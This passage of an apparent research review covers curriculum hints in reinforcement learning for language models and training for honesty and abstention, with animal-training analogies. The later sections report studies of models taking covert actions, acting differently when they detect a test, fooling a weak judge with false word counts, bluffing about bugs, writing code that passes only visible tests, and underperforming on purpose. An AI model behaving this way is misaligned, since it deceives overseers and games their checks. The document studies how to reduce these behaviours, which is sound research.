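One shortcut is to show the model a hint while it writes an answer, then remove the hint from the input when training on that answer. Liao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which averaged 56.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed in the input during training. Without the hint, the model can assign very low probability to the successful answers, so the shortcut has some of the same problems as training on someone else's solutions.

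### POPE: equal practice with and without the hint

POPE, the method that Qu and colleagues developed for their hard problems, works as follows:

1. Take a human-written solution to a problem that the model has failed in all 128 attempts, and cut it off at several evenly spaced points.
2. Let the model try the problem with each of these openings, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one success. If none does, pick a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
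3. Make two versions of the problem. One includes the opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the other is the original problem.
4. Train the model by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of both versions.

The opening stays the same length throughout training, and only a correct final answer earns reward.

The table compares training without hints to training with POPE. The model received no hints in any of these tests. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

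| Training problems | Hard set, success per attempt | Hard set, solved within 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% → 15.5% | 32.9% → 42.5% | 31.0% → 37.8% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% → 14.3% | 23.8% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 38.1% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 36.4% | 37.0% → 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, hints raised its success rate per attempt by just two percentage points. Hints helped far more when the training set also contained easy problems. Without hints, adding easy problems badly hurt progress on the hard ones, but with hints, adding about 1,000 easy problems lowered success on the hard set only from 15.5% to 14.0%. The hints probably helped by making early successes on the hard problems more common, so that the easy problems no longer dominated the training updates.

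The model had trained on the hard set, so HMMT is the better test of general skill. The HMMT score improved in all three comparisons, though by only one point in the second. On AIME 2025, hints made almost no difference once the training set included about 1,000 easy problems (61.9% without hints and 62.0% with hints).

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer in two steps. With the hint, the model learns to finish the problem from where the opening stops. Without the hint, it then only has to reach a similar point by itself, because it already knows how to continue. Backward chaining works the same way when a dog first learns to drop a toy into a box and later learns to fetch the toy.

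Unlike a dog trainer, however, POPE never gradually hands over the earlier steps to the learner. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model practices some of these steps anyway. Models that reason at length often restate what they have been given, check it and go back to try something else, so an attempt that starts in the middle of a solution can include practice on the beginning.

### What happened when the model could not restate the hint

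To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction that came with the partial solution. They told the model to use the partial solution and continue from the next step, without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in it.

The model then solved more problems with hints, but fewer of the original problems within 32 attempts. Qu and colleagues also compared the model's solutions to one problem. After ordinary POPE training, the model used several of the hint's ideas even when the hint was absent, but after training with the new instruction, it took a different approach and used few of them.

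Restating may help for a simpler reason. Reinforcement learning trains only the tokens that the model writes. If the model repeats a step from the hint in its own words and then succeeds, the update makes it more likely to write that step. If it continues from the hint without restating the step, the update trains only the later steps.

The experiment compared only two instructions with one model, and the new instruction may have changed the answers in other ways. Still, a developer who judged the two instructions by the model's success with hints would have picked the one that taught it less.

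### QuestA: a shorter hint after 100 steps

Li and colleagues also used the openings of solutions, but shortened them on a fixed schedule. They started with 220,000 mathematics problems and kept the 26,000 that were hardest for a small model. Each problem came with the first half of a written solution for the first 100 training steps, and with the first quarter for the remaining 1,900.

They trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model that already had strong mathematical skills, and averaged its scores on five competition-level tests without hints.

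| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| No hints, 2,000 steps | 60.4% |
| Half of the solution, 2,000 steps | 60.3% |
| Half for 100 steps, then a quarter for 1,900 | 63.3% |

Training with the longer hint throughout was no better than training without hints. When Li and colleagues shortened the hint, the model gained about three more points. It also learned faster, reaching 61.1% after 1,100 steps, slightly more than the model without hints reached after 2,000.

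The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of shortening the hint. Li and colleagues trained only on problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. Before training, about 1,850 problems qualified when the hint was half of the solution, and about 10,650 qualified when it was a quarter. The model that kept the longer hints may therefore have had far fewer problems to learn from.

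A third stage without hints brought no further gain. By then the hints gave only a quarter of the solution, which made the problems only slightly easier, so removing them took away little help. The untrained model failed 3,812 problems in all eight attempts without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and 143 with half. Most of QuestA's training was therefore close to unaided practice, although every problem came with a hint.

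### Giving help only after failure

A developer can also let the model try each problem alone and add a hint only if every attempt fails. The hints then stop as soon as the model no longer needs them, so the developer doesn't have to schedule their withdrawal.

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives no hints during the first 15% of training. Many early failures disappear without help, for example once the model learns how to format its answers. After that, if all eight rollouts for a problem fail, the model tries again with a hint about a relevant concept. If it keeps failing, it gets more concepts, then a plan in up to four parts, and finally up to four steps of the solution. The first success replaces one of the eight failures, so GRPO has a group with one success and seven failures.

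On seven mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% with this method and 45.2% with ordinary GRPO. About three-quarters of the gain came from the three smallest tests, and the model gave only one answer to each question. On AIME 2024, for example, it solved 13 of the 30 problems, compared with 9 under ordinary GRPO.

When hints were available from the first step, the average fell to about 46%, barely above ordinary GRPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dependence on hints. Hint-free periods lasting anywhere from 10% to 40% of training gave similar results.

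They also tested how to order the hints, and found that starting with weak hints and keeping stronger ones in reserve worked best. The average was 48.4% when the model went straight to solution steps, and 47.7% when it got all the parts of each kind of hint at once. Leaving out the solution steps lowered the average to 48.0%, so abstract hints were not enough by themselves.

Liao and colleagues later ran Scaf-GRPO on three other models, and it scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO on all three, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. They used different training problems, did not select them for difficulty and had another model write the hints. They were also comparing Scaf-GRPO with their own competing method, but the result suggests that Scaf-GRPO's benefit depends heavily on the setup.

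In the SAGE method, the current version of the model reads a reference solution during training and writes its own hints at three levels of detail. One example problem is to find every base b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The weakest hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b. The strongest gives the results, b + 7 and 9b + 7, and suggests subtracting a multiple of the first from the second. The model still has to work out that b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49.

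In SAGE, the model first tries a problem without a hint each time it comes up. The hint level rises by one only if every rollout in the group fails, and all rollouts in a group get the same hint. SAGE beat ordinary GRPO on all three models, by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2, 1.3 for Qwen3 and 1.2 for Qwen2.5. Llama needed hints for fewer problems as training progressed.

Llama probably gained the most because it had the most problems it couldn't solve on its own. With ordinary GRPO, it never produced a correct answer to 40% of the training problems, and SAGE reduced this share to 30%. For Qwen3, the share was only 1.3%, so hints could make few more problems useful for training.

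SAGE also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5, because each failed group led to another round of attempts. The two methods ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show which would score higher given equal computing time. A faster version of SAGE, which took about 1.2 times as long as GRPO, could raise a problem's hint level after a low success rate but never lower it. Its scores fell between those of GRPO and the full method on all three models. This fits the idea that the model should keep returning to unaided attempts, but this version also reacted more slowly to failure, which could also explain why it scored below the full method.

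Using hints mattered more than how strong they were. In a separate experiment on 4,500 very hard problems, Qwen3 averaged 54.1% on the six tests after training without hints. After training with its own hints at a fixed level, it averaged 56.7% at the weakest level, 56.4% at the middle and 57.1% at the strongest. In a longer run, it averaged 59.2% when the level was adjusted to its results, compared with 58.3% when the level stayed at the middle throughout.

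The model did better with hints that it rewrote as it learned than with hints prepared in advance. In the longer run at the middle level, it averaged 58.3% with the rewritten hints, 56.5% with fixed hints from the stronger model GPT-5, and 55.4% with fixed hints that it had written itself before training.

### A teacher that revises the hints

AutoScaffold uses a second language model as a teacher. Every ten training steps, the teacher reads some of the student's attempts, looks for the reasons the student fails and revises the hints. It can write a strategy for a whole class of tasks or a hint for a single problem. The student sees a class's strategy in at most half of its groups of rollouts, so it always gets some practice without the strategy.

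A strategy based on a few failures may not help with other tasks, so the program tests each proposed strategy on a separate set of tasks from the same class. It compares the student's success with the new strategy, the old one and none, and the teacher decides which to keep. The teacher is told to start withdrawing a strategy once the student succeeds more than 50% of the time without it.

For example, in one run on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the student acts through text commands, the teacher reviewed heating tasks at step 30. Objects can be heated only in the microwave, but in the failed attempts the teacher read, the student kept going to the coffee machine or the stove. The student completed 11 of 20 heating tasks when shown the current strategy and none without it. The teacher kept showing the strategy often but rewrote it specifically for heating.

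This is prompt dependence at an early stage of learning. In the main experiment, the student succeeded on 94% of heating tasks without hints by the end of training, so a large early gap doesn't have to last.

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Scaf-GRPO) tested AutoScaffold in four areas, always without hints at test.

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | AutoScaffold |
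|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks | 86.7% | 93.9% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics, Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Writing correct code for graphics chips, easiest level | 59% | 63% |

In mathematics, the teacher improved little on simpler methods. SAGE had already reached 70.0% with Qwen3. With Nemotron, AutoScaffold needed only 350 steps to beat the score QuestA had reached after 1,100, but QuestA's final score of 63.3% was higher. The gains were clearer on the household tasks, where one strategy can help with many similar tasks.

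The team then removed or changed parts of the method on ALFWorld.

| Version | Success without hints |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| Revised every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Revised every 5 steps | 90.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.7% |
| Class strategy shown on every task | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees only a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| New strategies not tested before use | 79.8% |
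| Fixed set of strategies from another project | 78.6% |

When the strategies appeared on every task, the student did slightly worse than with reinforcement learning alone. The 86.7% comes from an earlier paper, so a difference of less than a point means little. But the student also scored almost eight points lower than with the full method, which is good evidence that it needed unaided practice. Relying on the number of mixed groups would have led to the wrong choice here, because any strategy that made them more common would have been kept on every task. That number doesn't measure whether the learning transfers.

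The fixed strategies did even worse, finishing 8.1 points below reinforcement learning alone. They were written for a different project, so their content could be to blame as well as the lack of revision. A separate test better isolates the effect of revision. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the team made three copies of the student and trained each for 20 more steps. One copy got the revised strategies, another kept the old ones and the third got none. The copy with the revised strategies did best every time.

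The teacher both added and withdrew help during training. In one ALFWorld run, it wrote broad procedures during the first 50 steps and then withdrew almost all of them. Later it added short reminders about the remaining mistakes, and showed them more often in the class of tasks that the student still struggled with. In mathematics, it lengthened the average opening from 29% to 34% of the solution before cutting it to 27%. An animal trainer likewise goes back to an easier stage when an animal has trouble.

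### Which parallels with prompting hold up

Zhang and colleagues took the idea of scaffolding from education, where it means support that fits what a learner can do and disappears as the learner improves. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and a 1976 paper on tutoring by Wood, Bruner and Ross, rather than work on animal training. The Scaf-GRPO team also drew on research about teaching children. Any resemblance to fading in animal training therefore arose because developers faced a similar problem, not because they copied animal trainers.

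Prompt dependence is the best-supported parallel between animal training and language model training. AutoScaffold's student did worse when it saw strategies on every task, and Scaf-GRPO lost most of its advantage when hints were available from the start. In POPE, the instruction that raised success with hints the most also lowered success without them. QuestA's result with the longer hint suggests the same dependence, although the smaller set of problems could also explain it.

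But the cause is probably different. A child may wait for a teacher to point because help always comes, whereas a language model answers whatever input it gets. Its difficulty is closer to a failure to transfer stimulus control, since it has learned what to do when the input includes the hint but not when the problem appears alone.

SAGE and Scaf-GRPO closely follow least-to-most prompting, since the model tries alone and gets stronger help only after it fails. QuestA is a simple two-level form of most-to-least prompting. None of these experiments compares the two orders on the same model and problems, so they don't show which is better for language models. The results with children don't show this either, because the methods had different advantages for different learners.

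There is little evidence that hints must be faded gradually in language model training. Terrace's pigeons made errors when the colors behind the lines suddenly disappeared, but POPE's model went straight from a full hint to none, and QuestA's hint shrank in a single step. POPE's model had practiced the problems without hints throughout training, so they were already familiar when the hints were removed. Regular practice without hints may make gradual fading unnecessary.

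Trainers in behavior analysis also often reward an independent response more than a helped one, but this method would need changes to work with standard GRPO. If a developer gave 2 points for each success in an unaided group and 1 point for each success in a hinted group, GRPO would cancel the difference, as it does with any factor that multiplies all the rewards in a group. The developer would have to give the unaided groups more weight in the update or include more of them.

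### Choosing a hint and deciding when to remove it

Before writing hints, a developer should train for a while without them and see how many problems the model still never solves. Sampling the untrained model can overstate the need for hints. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3 never solved 22% of the training problems, but it produced a correct answer to nearly all of them at some point during ordinary GRPO. Hints can add little if few problems remain unsolved. If many remain, the developer should start with the weakest hint that produces some successes. The hint doesn't need to raise the success rate to 50%, because at 10% more than half of groups of eight attempts already contain both successes and failures, and the model still has to do most of the solving itself.

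The evidence for weak hints is moderate. Scaf-GRPO did better when it tried abstract hints first, and QuestA improved after its hints became shorter, but SAGE's three fixed levels gave nearly equal results. A developer with only one usable hint for each problem should probably use it rather than spend much effort on finer levels.

Training should include unaided attempts from the start. An equal mixture of hinted and unaided attempts is a reasonable default, because POPE used one and AutoScaffold showed its strategies in at most half of the groups, but nobody has shown that half is the best share. Having the model try every problem without a hint first, as SAGE does, gives it more chances to work unaided but takes more computing time. If the model reasons in writing, the developer should also let it restate the hint.

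When to remove a hint should depend on how often the model succeeds without it. AutoScaffold's 50% threshold is a sensible starting point, since further help above that rate tends to make mixed groups less common. The team chose it partly from theory and did not compare it with others. QuestA shows that a fixed schedule can also work, but its 100-step first stage may not suit another model.

The developer can set aside some problems and test the model on them every few dozen steps, both with and without hints. If both success rates are rising, training can continue unchanged. If neither rises, the hint is probably too weak or doesn't address the real difficulty. If only the rate with hints rises for several tests in a row, the model is becoming dependent on hints, and the developer should increase the share of unaided attempts or shorten the hint. When unaided success passes the threshold,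 the developer can remove the hint but should keep testing those problems, and bring it back if the model starts failing every attempt again.

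## Can these methods teach honesty and caution that a model rarely shows?

These methods can teach honesty and caution up to a point. Written instructions and example answers can get a model to admit mistakes or decline to guess, even if it almost never did so before, and reward can then make the behavior common. It is harder to get the model to do this at the right times, and there is less evidence that the behavior lasts.

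Unlike a rare mathematical solution, "I don't know" is something any model can write, and a single sentence in the input may be enough to prompt it. But a model that gave this reply to every question would be useless. It has to learn to answer when it would be right and decline when it would be wrong, much as Terrace's pigeons learned to discriminate between red and green keys. Terrace always knew which color was lit, but a developer often doesn't know which answers are wrong.

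### Declining to guess

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a small IBM model, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, hard mathematics problems. They told it to answer only if it was certain and otherwise to write "I don't know". It declined to answer 0.03% of the time, so only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts would contain an "I don't know".

They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for declining to answer. Groups with both right and wrong answers still produced updates, so training did not stall. Correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never declined to answer.

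The model first learned to answer "I don't know" through fine-tuning on examples, a randomly chosen 30% of which had that answer. After reinforcement learning, it declined to answer 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong.

That is half as many wrong answers as before training, but the model had not learned much about when to decline. It got 57% of the problems it attempted right, compared with 66% for the model trained by reward alone. Random examples may have taught it to decline regardless of difficulty. But a version trained on examples with refusals only for questions the model had previously got wrong did even worse, with 21% right. Jha and colleagues think those examples contained too many refusals for the model to recover.

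The reward for declining also has to suit the model. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Declining for a reward r therefore pays better when

p < (1 + r)/2

Jha and colleagues tried several rewards on multiple-choice medical questions, without examples. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right, and Qwen-3-4B, a stronger model, got 68% right.

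| Reward for declining | Declining pays when p is below | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite declined to answer much more often once the threshold passed its average accuracy. With a reward of 0.3 for declining, it would average only about −0.06 per question by always answering as it did before training. The tests used only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

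A model that always declines has trouble recovering, because identical rollouts produce no update. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, where a small network in a maze could get a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. With a standard algorithm, the network retreated every time when the smaller reward was 0.3 or more, and almost stopped retreating when it was 0.1.

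Their alternative is to maximize

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error)

where c sets how cautious the model should be. A logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training pushes harder to restore success as it becomes rarer. The method still has to sample a success before it can strengthen one.

Arora and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics this way at five levels of caution, adding a sentence to each problem that said which level to use. On AIME, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones far better than Granite did. But the result doesn't show how the model would behave if nobody asked it to be cautious.

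*Abstain-R1* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that leave out necessary information. Training starts with examples of declining to guess, then asking for the missing information or pointing out what it is. Reinforcement learning follows. This comes close to teaching a model to ask before acting, but it requires questions that the developer already knows are unanswerable.

### When a bluff pays better

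Honesty can also disappear during training if a false claim earns more reward than an honest one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program had a bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which no test can fully confirm but which always earned a reward b.

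Suppose the model reports a bug by giving an input meant to make the program fail, and the input works with probability p and earns the model r when it does. The model then earns pr on average for being honest about a buggy program, and b for bluffing. No run that started with pr above b ended in bluffing. Some runs that started with pr slightly below b bluffed more at first but ended mostly honest, because the model got better at proving its claims before bluffing had completely replaced honesty.

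Suppose a bluff gets a reward of 1, a working proof gets 1.2 and a failed proof gets nothing. If the model's proofs work 70% of the time, an honest attempt averages 0.84, so training favors bluffing. If practice raises the success rate to 90%, an honest attempt averages 1.08, and training favors honesty.

Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest rewarding honesty generously at first and reducing the reward after the model improves. On a logic task, they started with a phase that rewarded only proven answers. The model then stayed at least 67% honest under a second reward, which favored bluffing for the untrained model. When the same model trained under the second reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They mention shaping as a precedent, although an animal trainer raises the criterion instead of reducing the reward.

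Too much reward for honesty led two code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy when pr was three times as large as b. A model could likewise learn to admit mistakes it hasn't made.

When honesty fell sharply on one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of case using the model's internal activity. The model still represented the difference but had stopped reporting it. The exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere, because these were small models on narrow tasks.

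### Answering with principles, then without them

Context distillation prompts a model and then removes the prompt abruptly. The model first answers with helpful text in its input, then learns to give similar answers without that text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed the method partly because such text takes up space in every input. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the text used in the 2021 paper consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant always behaved as intended.

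*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) writes the loss as the average, over questions x, of

D_KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p_new(y | x) )

Here t is the helpful text, y is an answer, and D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the original's. If the original model admits an error 60% of the time with the text, and the new model does so 5% of the time without it, the loss for this choice is about 1.15. The loss falls to zero when the new model also reaches 60%.

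The student can therefore learn to make an admission that it would almost never make without help. Because the answers are also in the model's own style, learning from them should limit the damage that copying other people's solutions can do. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) used the method to have a model solve problems in written steps and then learn to give the final answers directly.

Liao and colleagues removed math hints in a similar way and got worse results than when they kept the hints in the input. One likely reason is that each hint applied to only one problem, while the same principles of honesty apply to many questions.

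Deliberative alignment adds written reasoning and a round of reinforcement. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it on its o-series models:

1. Put the relevant safety rules in the input, and have the model reason about them before answering.
2. Keep the answers that score well with a second model, which can also see the rules.
3. Remove the rules from the input, and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and the answers.
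4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores in the reward.

The reasoning refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them on its own. In a sense the prompt remains, but the model now supplies it.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research later used the method to teach honesty. The principles in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) forbid covert actions and require the model to report any violation. Covert actions are defined as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. Researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks.

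| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The smaller improvement in realistic conversations matters most for ordinary users, although OpenAI measured it differently. After training, the models' reasoning also included more statements that they were being tested. When researchers removed these statements, covert actions increased. Some of the honesty may therefore depend on signs of a test, much as a dog may sit only when it sees a treat.

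These figures are encouraging evidence that honesty can carry over to new situations. They don't measure whether it survives later rounds of training.

### A separate reward for confessing

An ordinary reward can discourage a model from admitting faults, because an answer that hides a fault may score higher than one that reveals it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, a message asked it for a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model listed the instructions its answer should have followed, stated whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

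A separate judge model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the answer. The model being trained could therefore cheat on a task, keep the reward and earn more by admitting it.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all attempts, including those in which it did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in 20% of attempts, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

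OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling its sentences with false word counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that an honest confession is usually easier to write and check than a convincing lie. If a lie fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. The judge doesn't need to know in advance what the model did wrong, so developers could train confessions on ordinary tasks.

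In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, training made the model more likely to say that its misconduct had broken a particular instruction, rather than say it was unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to perform badly on purpose. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

Confession training improves a report that the model gives on request. The request is never faded out, and the model sometimes confesses to things it hid in its main answer. This suits a developer who wants to monitor a model and can always ask for the report. But confessions given on request are weak evidence that the model would volunteer an admission to a user, and the training does not prevent the misconduct.

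### Asking for the behavior you don't want

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses prompt dependence. The developer requests an unwanted behavior during training so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every training input included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without that sentence.

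They suggest that the request makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behavior. In the simplified model from earlier, fine-tuning raises an answer's score at the rate 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. If the request raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, the rate falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that cheated by working only for the test the model could see. Requesting such programs during training made the model cheat less afterwards. With two of the four requests they tried, it also solved more problems than before training.

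Requests that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better, but wording mattered a lot. In a test on mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did much more to stop the model from agreeing with users' wrong answers than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". The protection may weaken with longer training.

Inoculation is almost the reverse of context distillation:

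| Method | Request present when writing the answers | Request present when training on them | Behavior later, without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Yes | No | More common |
| Inoculation prompting | Usually no | Yes | Less common than after ordinary training |

This suggests that if a developer fine-tunes a model on honest answers but leaves "admit any mistakes" in every input, the model may learn to be honest mainly when the input includes that instruction.

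Pryor similarly advises animal trainers to put an unwanted behavior on cue and then never give the cue. The owner of a dog that barks too much could teach it to bark at the word "speak" and then stop using the word. The owner also stops rewarding all other barking, so the dog learns that barking earns a reward only after the cue. In basic inoculation, however, every training example contains the request, so the model gets no practice at behaving well without it. The dog also barked before training, whereas inoculation tries to stop a model from picking up a new habit.

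A dog's owner can avoid saying the cue word, but a user might give a model its cue by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inputs resembling the request could bring back the unwanted behavior, even if they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or including reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the request contained an invented word, and telling the model that the word did not apply often still triggered the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the original request produced.

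*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to put the request back and train the model to answer as it does when the request is absent.

Adding good examples can also hide bad behavior without removing it. Training on insecure code can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code. In standard tests, less than 0.4% of the model's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code.

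### Illustration: one admission in 1,000 attempts

Suppose a coding assistant writes a short report after each program. When the program is faulty, the report identifies the fault in 1 of 1,000 attempts. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Only about 1 in 125 groups of eight rollouts would include a report that identifies the fault, so the developer needs a prompt to elicit such reports more often.

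The developer tries several instructions and finds that "List anything that may not work" raises the rate of accurate admissions to 10%. Collecting 1,000 of them then takes about 10,000 attempts on faulty programs instead of a million. The developer adds 1,000 accurate reports on working programs, so that the model doesn't learn to admit faults in every program, and removes the instruction before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model identifies 5% of faults without the instruction, and about a third of groups contain both an admission and a failure to admit.

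In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the report separately from the program. Saying that the program works earns 1 if the developer's tests find no fault. Those tests miss 40% of faulty programs, so a false assurance earns 0.4 on average. An admission earns a reward only if it includes an input that makes the program fail, and the model finds such an input in 30% of its attempts. With a reward of 1, attempting an honest admission would earn 0.3 on average, less than a false assurance, so the developer starts with a reward of 2, which raises the average to 0.6. Once the model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the developer can cut the reward to 1 and the average will still be 0.6.

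Because a third of groups are already mixed, this training can use only unaided trials. If fine-tuning had raised the rate only to 0.5%, about 4% of groups would be mixed. The developer could then restore the instruction in half of the groups and track admissions with and without it. If admissions rose only with the instruction, that would be a sign of prompt dependence.

The final test uses no instruction and a new kind of work, such as spreadsheets. It includes 500 correct results and 500 faulty ones, and the model made the faults itself. The requests look like those of ordinary users. Some also resemble the training tasks, and others press the model for a confident answer, to check whether these cues change its behavior.

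Suppose the model admits 300 of the 500 faults and reports a fault in 25 of the 500 correct results. If 10% of its results are faulty in ordinary use, 1,000 results would include 60 true admissions, 40 missed faults and 45 false alarms. The developer would have to decide whether users will still take the warnings seriously when more than 40% of them are false. The test is worth repeating after each later round of training, since a reward for confident answers could make the admissions rare again.

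## Where does the comparison between animals and language models fail?

The comparison is weakest for keeping the learner working and strongest for getting a first success. Much of an animal trainer's skill goes into managing appetite, fatigue, fear and discouragement, which have no established counterpart in a language model. A developer can also copy the learner or undo a week of training, which no animal trainer can do.

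### Clicker training for a robot dog

Engineers adapted animal training methods for robots before large language models existed. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks by editing one set of built-in action sequences in response to rewards. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues applied clicker training to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Their co-author Ádám Miklósi later compared copying with shaping in real dogs.

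*Training of autonomous robots*, a patent on clicker training for AIBO, describes an early prototype in which the trainer waited for the robot to sit and then said "sit". This took too long when the robot had many behaviors to name. With the clicker method, the trainer says "good" when the robot gets closer to the target behavior and "Bravo!" when it gets there. To teach digging, the trainer said "good" when the robot sat and again when it raised a front paw, then "Bravo!" when it dug. The trainer then gave the command word. The robot could not tell whether the word meant digging or the whole sequence, so it performed all three actions, then shorter versions, until it heard "Bravo!" again.

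The robot dog AIBO already had a program for digging, so the training only found a rare behavior in a fixed set and gave it a name. The designers also had to specify which behaviors were similar and program the robot to try a similar one after each "good". Developers don't specify these similarities for a language model. Similar answers share parameters, so rewarding one usually changes the probability of the others, though not always as developers expect.

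In *Who's a Good Robot?!*, Paci, Tiddi and colleagues suggest dog training as a model for people who teach robots, because current methods are hard for ordinary users. Making the teacher's job easier matters less for language models, since a program usually gives the rewards.

### Six ideas from a rodent laboratory

A neuroscientist with 20 years of experience training rats and mice has proposed six ideas for training language models to behave as intended. The neuroscientist first assumed that released models keep changing their parameters in response to each user, but corrected this after readers objected. Replying to one reader, the neuroscientist instead described the idea as a model developing a different persona over long use with one person. This can happen with fixed parameters because earlier messages remain in the input and influence later answers.

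The first idea is to begin giving feedback as soon as a model does anything identifiably good or bad, because just-weaned rats learn discriminations more quickly and reliably than adults. But a very young model does little that is worth rewarding. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The models solved arithmetic problems set in stories, for example about animals in a zoo. Later reinforcement failed to carry the models' skills over to a type of story that made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, but at 1% it worked even on the hardest problems.

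Early experience therefore matters, but in this experiment it consisted of examples rather than rewards. With total computing fixed, adding a stage of well-chosen examples just before reinforcement also beat reinforcement alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Age may matter for networks too. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) cites research in which networks trained for a long time on changing targets lost some of their ability to learn. But a rat's brain becomes less adaptable naturally with age, while a developer chooses how much each update changes a model. None of these experiments tested the neuroscientist's main hope, that good behavior taught early would be harder to remove later.

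The second idea is to mark the exact point where a model does something right or wrong, as a click does for a dog. Smith and Davis list three functions that Pryor gave the click: it becomes rewarding through its link with food, it marks the response, and it fills the wait until the food arrives. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) compares these three explanations. Only marking has a clear counterpart in language models. The training program stores the whole rollout and can attach a score to any token hours later, so there is no wait to fill. But standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the model still gets no information about which part earned the credit.

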